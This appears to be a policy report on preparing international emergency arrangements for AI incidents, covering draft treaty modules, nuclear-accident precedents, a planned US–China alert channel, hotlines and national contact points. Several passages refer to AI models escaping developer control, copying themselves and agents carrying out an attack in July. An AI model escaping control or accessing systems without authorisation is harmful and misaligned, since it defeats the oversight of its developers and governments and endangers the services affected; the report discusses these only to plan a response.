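*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction more harmful. It therefore recommends that, before a crisis, governments prepare draft agreements, networks through which technical experts can compare evidence, and private diplomatic channels for urgent messages.

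Chatham House also recommends that existing institutions write their own emergency procedures, which they can do without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, and Chatham House proposes extending them to financial shocks caused by AI. If a model that many banks used began making the same ruinous trades, the board could help regulators compare what they were seeing and restrict the model at the same time. The board cannot compel anyone, so each regulator would still need legal authority in its own country.

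Once negotiators have settled an agreement's scope and main duties, they divide the text into modules so that governments can adopt the part that fits the crisis. Governments might adopt the module on notification if a model escapes, or one on sharing biological data if the threat is an AI-designed pathogen. An amendment procedure lets them correct the text later. Governments can approve the wording long before they agree to be bound by it, which leaves them fewer decisions to make during a crisis.

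### The nuclear precedent

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping them respond. The notification convention took effect on 27 October.

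Negotiators could move so quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The negotiators also made the notification convention easy to bring into force by requiring the consent of only three countries. The convention requires governments to keep a contact point available at all times and, if an accident may affect other countries, to tell them what happened, when and where.

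Governments still do not always acknowledge radioactive releases, despite the convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and no other government accepted responsibility. The levels were probably too low to trigger the convention's duty to notify.

Neighbouring countries eventually detect the fallout from a large nuclear accident, so a government gains little by hiding it, but an AI model that has copied itself may leave nothing for other countries to measure. An AI agreement should therefore require governments to notify other countries once a model has escaped its developer's control and could reach foreign systems, even if no other country has noticed any harm.

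Chatham House uses a different example, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. Countries first proposed such an amendment in 2009, and a US-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. The example is good evidence that a draft can remain useful until enough governments support it, but because no sudden emergency produced the final deal, it does little to show that a draft speeds up a response to a crisis.

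### What exists in late 2026

None of the arrangements below has a publicly known record of use in an AI emergency.

| Arrangement | Purpose | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | The leaders agreed to create it in September 2026 |
| US–China AI dialogue | Discussion of risks and benefits | Held a first session in September 2026 |
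| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Joint tests of models |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Scientific advice and debate | No operational role in emergencies |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies describe how they manage risks | Published voluntary reports, which are not incident alerts |
| Financial Stability Board | Coordination between financial authorities | Dealt with financial shocks from other causes |
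| Budapest Convention contact network | Urgent requests to preserve computer evidence abroad | Helps police in ordinary cybercrime cases |

The network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. Chatham House considers it the most viable host for international rapid-response teams, which would start with allies that already share intelligence. The institutes know how to test models and have agreements with developers. However, China was not a founding member, and a team of testers would still need someone with legal authority to act on its advice.

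The Budapest Convention of 2001 may be the most useful arrangement in the first hours. Each member must have a contact available day and night to help other countries' investigators preserve data before anyone deletes it. The United States, Britain and Australia are members, but China and Russia are not. The convention deals with criminal evidence, so officials could use it to save an AI agent's activity logs but not to have the agent stopped.

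### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hugging Face attack came two months later and may have made the talks more urgent. The first session took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

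On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could have blocked the alerts. Within a week, both governments announced that they would set up the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two statements. Their main difference is that the White House used the term "SI", for super intelligence, while China used "AI".

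EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that no public document named who would staff the U.S.-China channel, which incidents either side must report or what should follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The main AI outcome Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

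The July attack shows that the channel would need to carry questions as well as confirmed warnings. Before OpenAI traced the agents, the United States could not have warned anyone that they were American, but it could have asked whether they were Chinese. If the channel carried only confirmed warnings, governments could not use it during the days when a wrong guess about the agents' origin is most dangerous.

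### Reasons to stay silent, and what hotlines have achieved

A government may keep quiet because a warning would reveal what its companies can do. If American officials told China that an unreleased model had escaped, they would disclose that the model existed and was good at hacking. They could reveal less by describing the attack instead of the model, giving the addresses involved and the flaw the agents used. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

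A warning can also attract blame. Australia's review sought options for a "failure to prevent" offence, so a foreign government that reported an incident to Australia might expose one of its own companies to prosecution. Countries could agree not to treat the first message as an admission of fault, while leaving investigators free to establish fault from other evidence.

Requests to shut down a model are likely to arouse the most suspicion. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad. If Washington then asked Beijing to switch off a leading Chinese model, Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether the emergency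 was real.

A narrow request is easier to believe. For example, Washington could ask China to block three addresses for 48 hours, attach the evidence, and promise to block any copies of the AI system on American servers. This would do little harm to a Chinese developer, so China would have less reason to suspect that the request was meant to slow a competitor down.

Older hotlines offer some support for these methods. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader took almost 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. The two governments opened a direct line the next year. In June 1967, during Israel's war with Soviet allies, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why they were flying. His message explained flights that Soviet forces could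 probably see for themselves and revealed almost nothing else.

There is less evidence on how well cyber hotlines work. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear communication centres for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration reportedly used that link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day, but nobody can show that the warning prevented one.

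A hotline also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary just after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon. The evidence shows that hotlines can carry a useful explanation, but not how many wars they have prevented, because historians can't know how a crisis would have gone without one. The case for building an AI hotline rests on its low cost. Operators in Washington and Moscow have sent each other test messages every hour for decades, and a new AI line would need the same routine to be reliable in an emergency.

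### What a country can arrange alone

A government can appoint a single contact point for AI incidents without a treaty, and staff it at all hours. It should give the number to every major developer, to its allies and to the UN directory of cyber contacts that opened in 2024. The person who answers must be able to reach the lead agency and the country's AI testers the same night. Services Australia had a cyber team working around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

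The government can also publish a standard form for messages that cross borders. It needs a few items that a company's report to its own government can omit:

- which country hosts the machines, if anyone knows;
- whether the sender believes the incident was deliberate, accidental or unexplained;
- exactly what the sender wants the recipient to do, and for how long.

Terms with foreign companies matter most, because they would have affected the 83 days that Australia lost before the email. A country could ask each developer to accept the following:

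1. Telephone the contact point within 24 hours of linking one of its models to unauthorised access in the country, however old the access is.
2. Preserve the evidence until the country's investigators have copied what they need.
3. Name an executive who can stop the model or block it from the country's networks, and accept urgent orders at a local office.
4. Warn essential services before withdrawing a model they use, as far as the developer's home government allows.

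A government can write these terms into its own purchases of AI services. It may also be able to attach them to approvals for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach has increased scrutiny of these approvals. A small country with few contracts to offer could copy a larger customer's wording, since a developer that has already accepted the terms elsewhere would find them easy to accept again.
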